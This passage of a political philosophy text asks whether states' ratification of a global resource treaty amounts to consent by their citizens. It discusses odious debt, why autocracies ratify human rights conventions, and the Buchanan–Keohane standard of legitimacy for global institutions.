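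Leif Wenar, another philosopher, draws on the article that opens both of the main human rights covenants of 1966, under which all peoples may "freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources". In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (2008) and *Blood Oil* (2016), he argues that a country's resources therefore belong to its people, and that a ruler who sells them without the people's authorisation is selling stolen goods. He does not require full democracy for authorisation, but roughly, citizens must be able to find out what the government is selling, discuss it and object without serious risk, and the government must respond to them to some degree. Kazanistan might pass this test, but a regime that jails people for asking where the oil money goes would fail it.

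The article's text says "peoples", although many of the governments behind it were thinking of colonial powers and foreign companies, and expected the state to exercise the people's rights. Almost every state has joined at least one of the covenants, including many dictatorships. A dictatorship's ratification can still count here, because a ruler needs no mandate to admit that something is not his, just as a thief can truthfully say who owns a car without the owner's permission.

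Wenar's argument supports a complaint on behalf of a whole population that never had a say, but it gives the nurse herself less help. Wenar argues that resources belong to peoples collectively, so a Kenyan majority could presumably dispose of Kenya's share over her objection. His argument also covers only what lies within a country's borders, so it leaves open who owns the deep seabed or the asteroids.

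#### The general's loan

A loan makes it easier to see who bears the cost of a ruler's signature. Suppose a general who rules 20 million people borrows $10 billion at 5 per cent interest, to be repaid in equal instalments over 30 years. The annual payment is

$10 billion × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻³⁰) ≈ $650 million,

or about $33 per resident. The general spends $4 billion on roads and clinics and moves $6 billion to his own accounts abroad. After five years he flees the country. The remaining 25 payments come to about $16.3 billion, and some of the taxpayers who make them will not have been born when he signed.

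Ordinarily, the state still owes the money. In 1927 Alexander Sack, a Russian-born jurist, described an exception for what he called odious debts. A new government may refuse to repay if the old regime borrowed without the population's consent and against its interests, and if the lender knew this. By that standard, the country might avoid repaying the $6 billion if the bank knew where the money was going, but it would still owe for the roads and clinics. Its annual payment would then fall to about $260 million.

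So under Sack's test, a lack of consent does not cancel a debt by itself. The population has to pay for the clinics because it received them and the lender acted in good faith, even though nobody asked whether it wanted them at that price. These are reasonable grounds for an obligation, but they are not consent. Likewise, if the general ratified the model treaty and its terms proved good for his people, his successors might have strong reasons to keep it, but the people would still not have agreed to it.

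Successor governments have seldom relied on Sack's doctrine of odious debt. Jayachandran and Kremer (2006), in *Odious Debt*, report that Zaire ran up more than $12 billion in debt under Mobutu Sese Seko, whose personal fortune reportedly reached $4 billion in the mid-1980s. They also describe how South Africa's first democratic government accepted the apartheid regime's debts, partly because it feared that default would put off investors. That decision is poor evidence that South Africans endorsed the original loans, since a borrower can repay a debt to protect its credit rating without agreeing that it owed the money. After the fall of Saddam Hussein, the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, agreed in 2004 to cancel 80 per cent of what Iraq owed them, but did so without endorsing the doctrine.

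Jayachandran and Kremer propose that an international body should announce in advance which regimes are odious. Banks that lent to these regimes afterwards would know that a successor could refuse to pay. A similar announcement could warn governments that a particular ruler's ratifications would not bind his successors permanently. Warning them in advance would be fairer than cancelling obligations years later. But it would prevent the model treaty from taking effect as written, because the treaty requires a permanent commitment from every state. The treaty would be harder to escape than the general's loan, which ends after 30 years and could be renegotiated by a later government.

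### Why autocracies ratify

An autocrat's ratification might still be evidence of what his people want, if he ratified because they wanted him to. The best evidence on this comes from the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, which requires states to prevent and punish torture. Dictatorships that practised torture seemed more likely to join than dictatorships that did not.

Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, explains this by dividing dictatorships into those that allow several political parties and those that allow one or none. In the second group, people are usually too frightened to challenge the regime, so it has less reason to torture them. Where several parties exist, opponents have some room to act, and the ruler tortures those who go further than he will tolerate. But the parties also have enough influence to win small concessions, such as joining the convention.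 Vreeland tested this with data from the 1980s and 1990s, comparing levels of torture and how soon each government joined. Multiparty dictatorships tortured more and were more likely to join.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, think that rulers join to intimidate their opponents. A ruler who joins the convention and goes on torturing is more likely to be prosecuted if he loses power, so he has more reason to cling to office, and his opponents know it. A ruler less determined to stay would not take the risk. Their mathematical model of this interaction predicts that heavy torturers are more likely to sign, and that signers face less opposition and stay in power longer. Their statistical tests supported these predictions. One should be a little careful with the result on survival, since rulers who already felt secure may simply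 have been more willing to sign.

If Vreeland is right, joining the convention was partly a response to domestic demands, so it was weak evidence of what at least some organised citizens wanted. If Hollyer and Rosendorff are right, joining was closer to a threat against those citizens. Other governments would receive the same document either way.

In the later paper *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argues that human rights monitors look harder for abuses than they used to and count more acts as torture, so a country can appear to get worse when its behaviour has not changed. Once Fariss allowed for this, states that had ratified the convention tended to respect human rights more than those that had not. His analysis covers democracies as well as dictatorships, so it does not directly refute either explanation, but it suggests that part of the original puzzle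 came from the measurements.

Nielsen and Simmons (2015), in *Rewards for Ratification?*, found almost no increase in aid, economic agreements or public praise after states ratified four human rights agreements. This weakens another common view, that poor autocracies ratify to please rich democracies, although rulers might still have ratified in the hope of rewards.

None of this research concerns a treaty like the model one, which would be much harder to sign and then ignore. But autocrats can clearly have reasons to ratify that have little to do with whether their people support the terms.

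### Silence under an unelected government

Silence can count as consent when objecting is easy and safe, as it was for Simmons's board members. Under many autocracies it is neither, so people's failure to object after their government consents does not show that they agree. According to Freedom House, six countries, including Russia, Iran and Belarus, fell to the lowest possible score for freedom of personal expression between 2020 and 2025 because of large-scale arrests or prosecutions for critical speech. Before a 2018 referendum in Burundi on lengthening presidential terms, members of a ruling-party militia reportedly assaulted people who spoke against the proposal in public.

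Silence is weaker evidence of support when people are afraid to object. Suppose half of a population supports a treaty, half opposes it, and only opponents ever speak out. In a free country, 60 per cent of opponents might do so. Out of every 100 people, 50 supporters and 20 opponents would then stay silent, so about 71 per cent of the silent people would be supporters. If fear leaves only 1 per cent of opponents willing to speak, the silent group contains 50 supporters and 49.5 opponents. This is almost the same split as in the whole population, so a person's silence is almost no evidence of what she thinks.

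Crout, in *The Consent of the Governed* (2024), goes further and argues that both express and tacit consent are almost impossible under autocracy. Consent requires an absence of duress and protection for dissenters, and where the state punishes disagreement, people can only agree. Some citizens benefit from the regime and sincerely support it, but in Crout's view this is not enough, because each individual must consent without fear of reprisal. She is surely right that agreement is poor evidence of consent when the state punishes refusal. But requiring each individual's consent would also disqualify every democracy, as she partly acknowledges when she says that ideal conditions are hard to achieve even there. Her requirement that dissenters be safe is more useful, since democracies can meet it fairly well.

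Researchers have tried to find out what people in autocracies would say if they were less afraid. One method is the list experiment, in which interviewers show one random group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list plus a sensitive one, then ask everybody only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed an opinion on it. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) compares list experiments with direct questions in China. More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments gave estimates between 50 and 70 per cent. The true figure could be lower, since some people may have distrusted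 the anonymous format too.

Direct answers evidently overstated support by a lot. Yet support of 50 to 70 per cent is more than many elected governments have, so people living under an unelected government do not necessarily oppose it. Even with that support, the Chinese government lacks a procedure by which the other 30 to 50 per cent could have voted it out.

#### Acclamation

Cheering crowds and overwhelming votes can be weaker evidence of consent than silence. In October 2002, Iraqi officials announced that all 11.4 million eligible voters had taken part in a referendum on Saddam Hussein's presidency and that every one of them had voted yes. Such a result mainly shows that refusing was unsafe, or that nobody counted honestly. Rousseau observed in *The Social Contract* (1762) that among enslaved citizens fear and flattery turn voting into acclamation. Switzerland's 54.6 per cent vote for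 joining the United Nations is much better evidence of consent, because Swiss voters could safely vote no.

Bhutan is a harder case. Its king gave up absolute power and the country held its first parliamentary elections in 2008, although many Bhutanese said they would rather he kept ruling. He probably had his subjects' sincere support as much as any recent unelected ruler did. But around 100,000 Nepali-speaking residents had fled or been driven out in the early 1990s, so the people most likely to object were no longer in the country.

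Even sincere support for a ruler does not authorise everything the ruler does. Emmanuel Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution whom Crout discusses, held that a community can delegate only as much of its power as is needed to maintain order. Its delegates hold that power in trust and cannot enlarge it themselves. Someone could reject his exact limit and still think that loving a king is different from authorising him to give away a share of the world's resources for ever.

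#### Accepting the treaty later

A population can sometimes approve afterwards what a ruler did without authority. Similarly, in private law, if an agent buys a house for a client without permission, the client can later adopt the purchase, provided she knows the important facts and is free to refuse. So if the general's country became a democracy, published the treaty he had signed and voted to keep it, the vote could supply the mandate he lacked.

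Merely leaving the old arrangement in place is much more ambiguous. Chile's current constitution dates from 1980, when Augusto Pinochet's military government put it to a vote without an electoral register. Elected governments later amended it heavily. In 2020, 78 per cent of voters chose to replace it, but voters rejected new drafts in 2022 and 2023, so it remains in force. Chileans had free debate and a secret ballot throughout, but it is still unclear whether they have accepted Pinochet's constitution or just haven't found one they like better.

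For silence or later acceptance to count as consent, people must at least be able to read the treaty, hear criticism of it, and organise against it without being punished, with enough time to do so. Their refusal must also make a difference. A country that democratised after ratifying the model treaty could meet every condition except the last. Its citizens could debate the treaty for years and vote against it by a large majority, but the second clause would still forbid the country to withdraw.

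## The Buchanan–Keohane standard for global institutions

A defender of the treaty might argue that the nurse has good reason to support the institutions behind it, even if she did not consent. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) proposed a test for when people have such reasons. Consent is only part of this test, which they call the Complex Standard.

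Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the UN Security Council and the International Criminal Court. Like governments, these bodies issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them, but they do not try to monopolise force within a territory, and they need the consent of states for their design and major actions. A treaty dividing the world's resources would presumably need a body of this kind to run it.

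### Less than justice, more than legality

Drivers hardly care which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same one, but governments that all prefer some common trade rules to none will still disagree about which rules are profitable and which are fair. Suppose 90 countries are considering three designs for a trade body, any of which would work if at least 60 countries joined, and a different 30 countries consider each design the most just. If every country joins only the body it considers most just, all three fail, although any of them would have been better than nothing. If the countries instead ask whether one particular design is good enough to support, that body could have 90 members.

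For Buchanan and Keohane, calling an institution legitimate means that it deserves support even from people who would have designed it differently. They think such judgments are useful largely because they make agreement on that support possible. The standard for legitimacy must therefore require less than justice, because people disagree too much about what global justice requires. Even if they agreed, refusing to support any unjust institution would be self-defeating, since progress towards justice needs institutions that work. But the standard must also require more than mutual advantage, because support that rests only on self-interest can disappear when interests change, and because people care whether, for example, a scheme to reduce air pollution shares its costs fairly.

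Legality is not enough for legitimacy either. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later paper about the Council, Buchanan and Keohane treat the campaign's legality and legitimacy as separate questions.

### Three simpler tests

The 2006 paper considers three simpler tests before proposing its own. The simplest test counts an institution as legitimate if and only if states created it by the recognised procedures of international law. A more careful version would require states to reaffirm their consent from time to time, so that they could check whether the institution was doing its job.

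Buchanan and Keohane reply that many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' human rights, and are therefore illegitimate. Such governments cannot make an institution legitimate by consenting to it, because they have no legitimacy to transfer. This applies the rule that people can give away only the rights they hold to governments as well.

Buchanan and Keohane reject a practical defense of state consent, which holds that requiring every state's agreement protects weak countries from strong ones, even if a dictator's signature confers no legitimacy. They think this protection is not worth letting a single tyranny deny legitimacy to a valuable institution. They also think weak states usually have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution, where the weak are in the majority, than from the same states acting alone.

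The objection that tyrants would have a veto applies only to the claim that every state's consent is necessary. If every state has already ratified a treaty, no tyrant has vetoed it, and the remaining question is whether the states' consent is sufficient. Only the other objection, that a state without legitimacy has none to transfer, addresses that question, but it is the more damaging one for anyone who wants to infer the nurse's agreement from two hundred ratifications.

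Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, thinks Buchanan and Keohane dismiss state consent too quickly. A rule against overriding a state's refusal constrains powerful countries, and the UN might not exist without a commitment to something like it. He also doubts that weak states are always safer inside institutions, some of which do not represent them equally or at all. Treating a state as a moral agent does not require respecting everything it does, since human rights campaigners treat a government as a moral agent when they blame it for torture.

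These are good reasons to keep asking for states' consent. The practice may protect people in small countries from people in large ones, and that protection is worth having even if some of the small countries have bad governments. But Karlsson Schaffer grants that state consent may not be sufficient for legitimacy, and a rule that protects Kenya from China does not give Kenya's government a mandate from Kenyans.

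#### Consent by democracies only

Counting only the consent of democratic states avoids the problem of governments that have no legitimacy to transfer. Buchanan and Keohane find this view much more plausible than counting every state's consent, but still insufficient, partly because a weak democracy may be unable to refuse.

Buchanan and Keohane cite the legal scholar Richard Steinberg on the Uruguay Round, the trade talks of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. Countries had to accept the results as a package, including patent rules that many poorer countries had resisted. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the older trade agreement, so a country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. India, a democracy, had opposed the patent rules early in the talks but joined anyway. On Buchanan and Keohane's reading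 of Steinberg, poor countries' consent was merely nominal because the alternative was so unattractive.

A seriously ill patient who agrees to surgery also has an unattractive alternative, and her consent is still valid. But the surgeon did not make her ill, whereas the large trading powers had themselves made refusal so costly. India's signature is therefore weak evidence that the WTO was a good bargain for India, though this does not prove that it was a bad one.

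Buchanan and Keohane also worry about people outside the consenting democracies. An elected government answers to its own voters, and democracies tend to be richer than other countries. If rich democracies all agreed to patent rules that made medicines more expensive, their consent would hold the institution accountable to voters who could mostly afford them. A patient under a dictatorship would have no say, even through her own government. Buchanan and Keohane add that delegation weakens voters' influence long before that influence reaches a global body.

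#### A world electorate

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the conditions do not exist for giving everyone in the world an equal say, which might otherwise remedy democracies' neglect of outsiders. The world's people have no political structure through which to control global institutions. A federation built from existing states would include many undemocratic governments and so share their lack of legitimacy. There is also no global public whose members are used to discussing common problems with one another and agree on which questions they should settle together. Besides elections, a democracy worth having needs a free press, an active civil society, and institutions that restrain officials and protect minorities.

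A supporter of global democracy could reply that a common public does not have to exist before a parliament, since in many countries it formed around one. That may be right in the long run, but people need to decide now whether to support the WTO, and a test that every existing institution fails would not help them tell the better ones from the worse.

### The parts of the Complex Standard

Buchanan and Keohane keep something from each view they reject. They still want democratic states to consent, but they add criteria for how an institution behaves and how well outsiders can examine and challenge it. They present this standard as provisional because both the institutions and ideas about global justice are still changing.

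#### Continuing consent

There is a strong presumption that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. Imposing rules on these states without their agreement would normally violate their people's right to govern themselves.

The presumption does not give each democracy a veto. Switzerland's long absence did not make the UN illegitimate, and a democracy waging an unjust war could not, by objecting, delegitimise a body set up to restrain such wars. Buchanan and Keohane leave open how to check that consent continues, but suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the founding treaty. Their later proposal for protecting new democracies also depends on continuing consent. An elected government could authorise friendly states in advance to intervene if it were overthrown by force, but Buchanan and Keohane say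 that any legitimate government should be able to revoke the authorisation at will.

#### Minimal moral acceptability

An institution must not persist in serious injustice, which mainly means violating basic human rights. Buchanan and Keohane limit the list to the rights that theorists dispute least: physical security, subsistence, and liberty, including freedom from slavery and forced occupations. They expect the requirement to become stricter as agreement about human rights grows. An institution that gradually opened up trade but abused human rights would fail the requirement despite its economic success.

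Violating a right is different from failing to promote it. The WTO might be able to do something about hunger, but that does not mean it has a duty to, let alone that it loses legitimacy if it does not. Buchanan and Keohane call it "duty dumping" to assign duties to whoever has the resources, and they object that this distracts people from working out how to share the burden fairly.

#### Comparative benefit

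The main reason to have a global institution is that it provides something people could not easily get otherwise. The case for supporting it weakens if it cannot do this, or if a feasible alternative would do much better and switching would not be too burdensome. A slightly more efficient alternative is not enough, since stability is also valuable.

If the people in charge of an institution could plainly improve it and refuse to, outsiders can infer that they are incompetent or not serious about its purpose. The paper's example is the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members included notorious abusers of human rights. Libya chaired it in 2003, more than thirty years into Muammar Gaddafi's rule. The UN replaced the commission with a new council in 2006.

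#### Institutional integrity

An institution should also follow its own procedures and pursue its declared goals. In the 1990s, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell oil under strict controls to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and the UN bodies supervising the programme did not follow their own rules. Buchanan and Keohane also cite research by the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that the IMF relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

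Comparative benefit concerns what an institution delivers now, while integrity gives some assurance about the future. An institution might do a lot of good this year despite widespread corruption, but nobody could be confident that it would keep doing so.

The more of the three criteria (acceptability, benefit and integrity) an institution satisfies, and the more fully it satisfies them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. In unusual cases, an institution can fall short on one and still be legitimate. For example, people might reasonably support a corrupt body that was protecting basic rights if every available alternative was worse and there was some hope of reform.

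#### Openness to informed criticism

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria, because its officials have most of the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add "epistemic virtues", which are features that help people find things out. An institution must give governments reliable information about what they are coordinating on. It must let those who hold it to account see how it works, and it must allow people to challenge and revise the "terms of accountability", which specify who may hold it to account, by what standards, and on behalf of whose interests.

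The World Bank shows why those terms matter. It has traditionally been very accountable to the countries that give it the most money, so critics who say it lacks accountability should instead object that it answers to the wrong people. Publishing more reports for the same donors would not fix that.

Outsiders can presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently hides what they need to judge it, just as a buyer who is not allowed to take a used car to a mechanic will assume that something is wrong with it. Independent groups can also collect different pieces of information about the institution. Officials do not know when somebody will combine them, so they have a reason to behave well even though no single critic knows as much as they do.

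### A trial run on the Security Council

Buchanan and Keohane later applied the standard to the Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto its decisions. This version of the standard has three substantive and three epistemic criteria, and omits the consent of democratic states.

| Criterion | Their assessment of the Security Council |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Poor. The most important negotiations are secret |
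| Accountability | Poor. No court can review its decisions, and permanent members pay little for misusing the veto |
| Capacity to revise its goals | Better. It now puts more weight on human rights, but the veto looks entrenched |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Generally met when the Council acts |
| Institutional integrity | Mixed. It is not consistently corrupt, but it failed to stop mass killing in Bosnia, Rwanda and elsewhere |
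| Comparative benefit | Positive, because studies find that peacekeeping works |

Buchanan and Keohane conclude that the UN Security Council is legitimate, although highly flawed. They deny that it has exclusive legitimacy, which would mean that nobody else could rightly authorise an intervention without its permission. In their view, if the Council repeatedly fails to protect people from atrocities and shows little prospect of reform, others may try to build something better.

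The verdict is reasonable, but it is hard to see how the standard produces it. In the 2006 paper, persistently withholding information creates a presumption of illegitimacy. The Security Council does badly on transparency but still passes, because Buchanan and Keohane base their conclusion on the substantive criteria. Their partial explanation is that the great powers might only make speeches if they had to negotiate in public. But someone who gave transparency and accountability more weight could accept every row of the table and reach the opposite conclusion.

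Karlsson Schaffer made a similar criticism of the original paper, which gives no way to rank its criteria. He suggests reading the standard as a list of liberal values that often conflict, which people must balance using political judgment. Buchanan and Keohane could accept much of this, since they never claimed to have a formula. A doctor can judge that a patient is healthy without a formula for combining blood pressure with eyesight. But the standard is meant to help people who disagree about justice agree on which institutions to support, and it becomes less able to do that as its verdict depends more on how each person weighs the criteria. It works best when an institution does well or badly on nearly all of them.

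### What passing proves

An institution that meets the standard has what Buchanan and Keohane call the right to rule, which is legitimacy in the normative sense. People subject to its rules have reasons to comply, or at least not to stop others from complying, that do not depend on what a particular rule says. Critics should normally try to reform the institution rather than bring it down.

This is weaker than the authority many philosophers attribute to states, which includes a duty to obey every law and a right to enforce the law by coercion and exclude rival authorities. Buchanan and Keohane think that is too much to claim for bodies that mostly lack the means to coerce. Reasons not to comply can also outweigh a reason to comply.

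Meeting Buchanan and Keohane's standard also does not prove that any individual consented to an institution. After a bus crash, a passer-by who knows first aid might tell people where to stand and whom to carry. They have good reason to do as she says, because she is competent and people would die in the confusion, but they have not appointed her. Similarly, if a global institution works well, respects basic rights and answers its critics, a person may have good reason not to obstruct it, but this does not mean that she has agreed to it.

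An institution that violated basic rights or concealed what it was doing would fail the Buchanan–Keohane standard even if every government in the world consented to it.

#### Benefits to whom

Even the claim that the nurse has a reason not to interfere needs a further step. Karlsson Schaffer points out that Buchanan and Keohane often do not say who benefits from an institution. As he reconstructs it, their argument seems to be that institutions give states goods that states could not otherwise obtain, so individuals should not interfere. He asks why a benefit to states should give individuals any reason not to interfere.

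His example is an institution for preventing irregular migration. It might suit the governments of both rich destination countries and poor origin countries, while harming would-be migrants and perhaps many other people in both. Whether it passes the test of comparative benefit depends on whose gains and losses count. The dam between Upriver and Downriver has the same structure, since both states gain while the people in the valley lose.

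Buchanan and Keohane can partly answer this criticism. They say institutions should move towards equal regard for everyone's fundamental interests, and their human rights requirement applies to individuals. But that requirement is deliberately minimal. A migration agreement could leave a person much worse off without enslaving her or threatening her life. The most natural fix is to count benefits to people instead of states, although this brings back some of the disagreement about justice that the standard was meant to avoid. Karlsson Schaffer prefers to start from Bernard Williams's demand that those who exercise political power be able to justify it to each person subject to it.

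### Should democracies have a special place?

By V-Dem's count, about a quarter of humanity lives in democracies, so the presumption in favour of democratic consent gives weight only to the governments of that quarter. Reclassifying India alone would change that share a great deal.

Karlsson Schaffer asks how much weight each consenting democracy should have relative to the others. India has more than 3,000 times as many people as Iceland, so it matters a great deal whether the two count equally. Buchanan and Keohane do not address this question or say what should happen when democracies disagree, as they often do.

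He also finds a tension in their argument, because they require democratic consent while saying that it is often involuntary and that delegation leaves voters with only nominal influence. Adding criteria about human rights or transparency would not make a weak state's consent more voluntary.

A possible answer is that refusal is more informative than acceptance. When a poor democracy joins an institution under pressure, its consent is weak evidence of the institution's merits. Refusal despite that pressure is much stronger evidence against the institution, because the democracy is willing to accept serious consequences to stay out. Requiring consent could then help reveal problems with an institution, even though consent doesn't prove that there are none. This would explain why Buchanan and Keohane treat democratic consent as presumptively necessary but never as sufficient.

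The Buchanan–Keohane standard would not justify putting democracies in charge. Buchanan and Keohane are sceptical of a proposal to let a coalition of democracies authorise military intervention when the Security Council does not. Democracies might claim humanitarian motives while pursuing their own interests, or underestimate the harm to foreigners, who cannot vote against them. Powerful states outside the coalition would probably see it as a hostile alliance, and China has already reacted very badly to the idea. Even if its members hold good elections, a body that large parts of the world reject may be unable to do its job.

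### Critics whom nobody elected

The Complex Standard relies heavily on journalists, campaigners and other outside groups to find information, explain it and put pressure on institutions. But groups such as Greenpeace and Human Rights Watch are unelected too. Those with the money to follow negotiations in Geneva are not representative of the world's population, and some depend on donors with their own interests.

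Buchanan and Keohane argue that many independent groups should monitor the institution, because they can also check one another. National legislatures should do most of the punishing, because they have real powers over governments and budgets. Under this division, outside groups need no mandate. For example, a reporter doesn't need to be elected to show that an official took a bribe.

The answer is convincing for facts like these but less so for the institution's aims. Buchanan and Keohane also want outside critics to challenge what an institution is for and whose interests it should serve. Someone who says that the WTO should put cheap medicines ahead of patents is doing more than supplying information, so it is fair to ask whom she speaks for. Buchanan and Keohane concede that, at present, their standard does not require everyone affected to take part in these debates. They expect opportunities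 to take part to widen if people accept the standard.

Autocracies are a further difficulty because their legislatures rarely punish anyone the ruler wants to protect, and many of these governments jail or expel independent monitors. Groups based abroad can still publicise what happens there, which is much better than nothing, but people in these countries would have little power to act on what they learned.

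Karlsson Schaffer argues that in this part of the standard, Buchanan and Keohane misdescribe political conflict as a lack of knowledge and then prescribe better information. Patients and drug companies could agree on every figure about prices and research and still disagree about how long a patent should last. Somebody has to decide, and the standard doesn't specify who. He adds that accountability requires the possibility of punishment, not just an exchange of reasons.

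This criticism is slightly unfair, since Buchanan and Keohane mention disagreement as well as uncertainty, include sanctions in their definition of accountability, and hope only to resolve or reduce disagreement. Information does settle some disputes, such as whether the IMF treated borrowers alike. But they mostly postpone the question of who decides by asking institutions to keep it open. That is reasonable for an institution that can change its terms later, but it is a poor way to defend a decision that nobody can reverse.

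### One test for very different institutions

An agency that measures the ozone layer can earn people's trust by being accurate, but people who must obey a body's laws can reasonably want a say as well. In *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman (2018) argues that the right principle of legitimacy, and the reasons for it, may depend on whether a body makes law, makes policy, carries it out or monitors others. She proposes five principles whose demands vary with these functions.

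Scherz and Zysset develop a related idea in *The UN Security Council, Normative Legitimacy and the Challenge of Specificity*. They think that the more power an institution has over people's ability to govern themselves, the more demanding its procedures need to be. Its power is greater if its rules cover more subjects, if those subjects matter more to people's autonomy, and if the rules apply without a national government having to adopt them.

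Buchanan and Keohane apply their standard to three powers of the Security Council: deciding on particular conflicts, making general rules, and referring situations to the International Criminal Court. The Council used the second power in 2001, when it required all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime. Only 15 states sit on the Council, so fewer than a tenth of the UN's members made a rule for the rest. A procedure that is good enough for sending peacekeepers to one border may not be good enough for making rules that bind every state.

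Buchanan and Keohane would demand less of an institution that provides something very valuable and has no good substitute, and they recognise that some bodies have larger responsibilities for human rights than others. These adjustments mainly make it easier for valuable institutions to pass, while Scherz and Zysset's makes it harder for powerful ones, so the two approaches diverge when an institution is both. Scherz and Zysset also allow that a very important purpose can sometimes make up for weak procedures. Even so, their approach seems safer for decisions with large and lasting effects, because the people who exercise great power are usually also the ones who say how much good it does.

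### Buchanan's later revisions

Buchanan later changed his accounts of both states and legitimacy. In the 2006 paper, states that respect rights and hold elections have legitimacy that they can help pass on to institutions. In *Reciprocal legitimation* (2011), he argues that a state's legitimacy towards its own citizens depends partly on whether it respects the human rights of people in other states. By this standard, a fairly elected government that treated its own people well while its army massacred foreigners would have a defective claim to rule even at home.

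He also argues that joining international institutions can make a state more legitimate, and that an institution can become more legitimate by helping states in this way. For example, if a human rights court gets a government to stop torturing prisoners, both have a better claim to support because fewer people are suffering. The reasoning would be circular only if neither the state nor the institution did anything to deserve support besides supporting the other.

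In *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013), Buchanan proposed the Metacoordination View. Maffettone and Ulas (2019), in *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence*, explain that it drops "the right to rule" as a general definition of legitimacy because some institutions only make recommendations. On this view, a legitimate institution deserves a certain standing, so that people treat it with enough respect for it to do its work without excessive costs. Hilbrich (2021), in *Legitimacy as the right to function*, also defines legitimacy broadly, since many global bodies neither coerce anyone nor create moral obligations.

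Buchanan's view is named for an earlier stage of coordination, in which people have to agree on the standards for judging an institution before they can coordinate through it. The 2006 paper already contained this idea, but Buchanan now gives the process of reaching agreement a larger role. On Maffettone and Ulas's reading, a philosopher cannot settle the criteria for a particular institution in advance. These criteria emerge from a social practice, and the philosopher's job is to say what would make that practice morally defensible. Widespread agreement is therefore not enough, since people might reach it in an indefensible way.

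Scherz and Zysset object that the view has people weigh an institution's risks against its benefits but leaves both mostly undefined. They define both in terms of equal autonomy, so a threat to people's ability to govern themselves counts as a serious risk even if the institution makes them richer. Maffettone and Ulas accept the view but think it leaves out who should take part in settling the standards and what moral limits they must observe. They think the answer should vary with the circumstances, including how critical the situation is, whether the institution already exists, and how motivated people are to take part. In an emergency, for instance, it might be reasonable to consult fewer people.

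The nurse has a large stake in who sets the standards for judging a global institution. If governments alone set them, they could choose standards that their own agreement automatically satisfies, and she would have no more say over the standards than she had over the treaty.

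## What state consent can justify without a mandate from individuals

A government without a mandate from the nurse might still protect her by refusing a bad treaty, and it might owe something to other countries once it has accepted a treaty. Several writers defend state consent on grounds like these, while denying that a state's consent is its citizens' consent. Most of their arguments are stronger than the claim that humanity agreed, but they support more modest conclusions.

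### What a state owes to those who relied on it

Follesdal, in *The Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority*, calls authoritarian governments' claims to act on behalf of their citizens "blatantly false" where nothing links the rulers to what citizens want. Yet he sees good reasons to hold these states to treaties on matters such as climate change and piracy, partly because of other states' expectations. Under what he calls the principle of non-manipulation, someone who deliberately leads others to rely on his future conduct should not then harm them by doing something else.

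Suppose two countries fish in the same shrinking lake. The general who rules one of them promises to halve its catch, so the other country scraps half its boats. If the general then sends out his whole fleet, he wrongs the neighbouring fishermen, whether or not his subjects approved the promise.

The principle also fills a gap in the usual account of treaties. An agreement that treaties are binding cannot be the only reason they bind states, because something must have made that agreement binding. At least one rule must therefore hold without consent, and a duty not to exploit other people's trust is a good candidate.

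However, this duty is owed to the neighbours, and it does not show what the general's subjects accepted. It also depends on what the neighbours could reasonably expect. They might reasonably rely on a dictator's fishing limit for a few years, but it is much less clear that they could rely on his subjects' great-grandchildren to keep a permanent bargain about all resources.

### The power to refuse

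Trinidad and Tobago once let its people complain to the UN Human Rights Committee about violations of their civil and political rights, but excluded complaints from prisoners on death row. In 1999 the Committee set the exclusion aside and agreed to hear such a prisoner. *The Human Rights Justification for Consent* (Padmanabhan, 2014) argues that decisions like this one, though they may help the prisoner, also harm human rights by weakening self-determination. The two main covenants of 1966 give all peoples this right, which includes freely pursuing their own development. A people that decides whether to permit abortion, or whether to prosecute the crimes of a former regime, shapes its society for decades. If outsiders can impose the answer, that people loses some of its power to govern itself. On this account, state consent matters because it protects that power for the people inside the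 state.

Padmanabhan admits that requiring state consent is not enough to protect self-determination, because some governments do not represent their people. He gives two reasons for keeping the requirement anyway. First, governments have no agreed test of which governments are representative, and they are unlikely to accept one they would fail. (Zaire's government told the Human Rights Committee that its people had opted for "Mobutisme", a system without political parties based on the president's teachings.) Any general weakening of the consent requirement would therefore restrict Sweden along with North Korea. Second, overriding North Korea's refusal would only move the decision to other bodies that also do not represent North Koreans, such as foreign governments, courts and committees.

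One can also defend the requirement of state consent by its results, since, as Karlsson Schaffer points out, it restrains powerful countries. Even someone who cares only about individual rights might therefore prefer a system based on consent to one that imposed liberal rules on everybody. This argument depends on how powerful governments would behave without the requirement, and their record gives the argument some support.

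Both arguments look weaker when the government is itself the main threat. If only the landlord has a key to a building's front door, the lock protects the tenants from burglars even if he is unpleasant, but if he is beating them, it also keeps out the police. North Koreans are closer to the tenants being beaten. Padmanabhan may be right that foreigners would represent them no better than their own government does. But if neither represents them, the choice should depend on who would treat them better, and a foreign ban on torture is better for them than their government's freedom to torture. The ban might achieve little without enforcement, but that is not a reason to respect the government's refusal to accept it.

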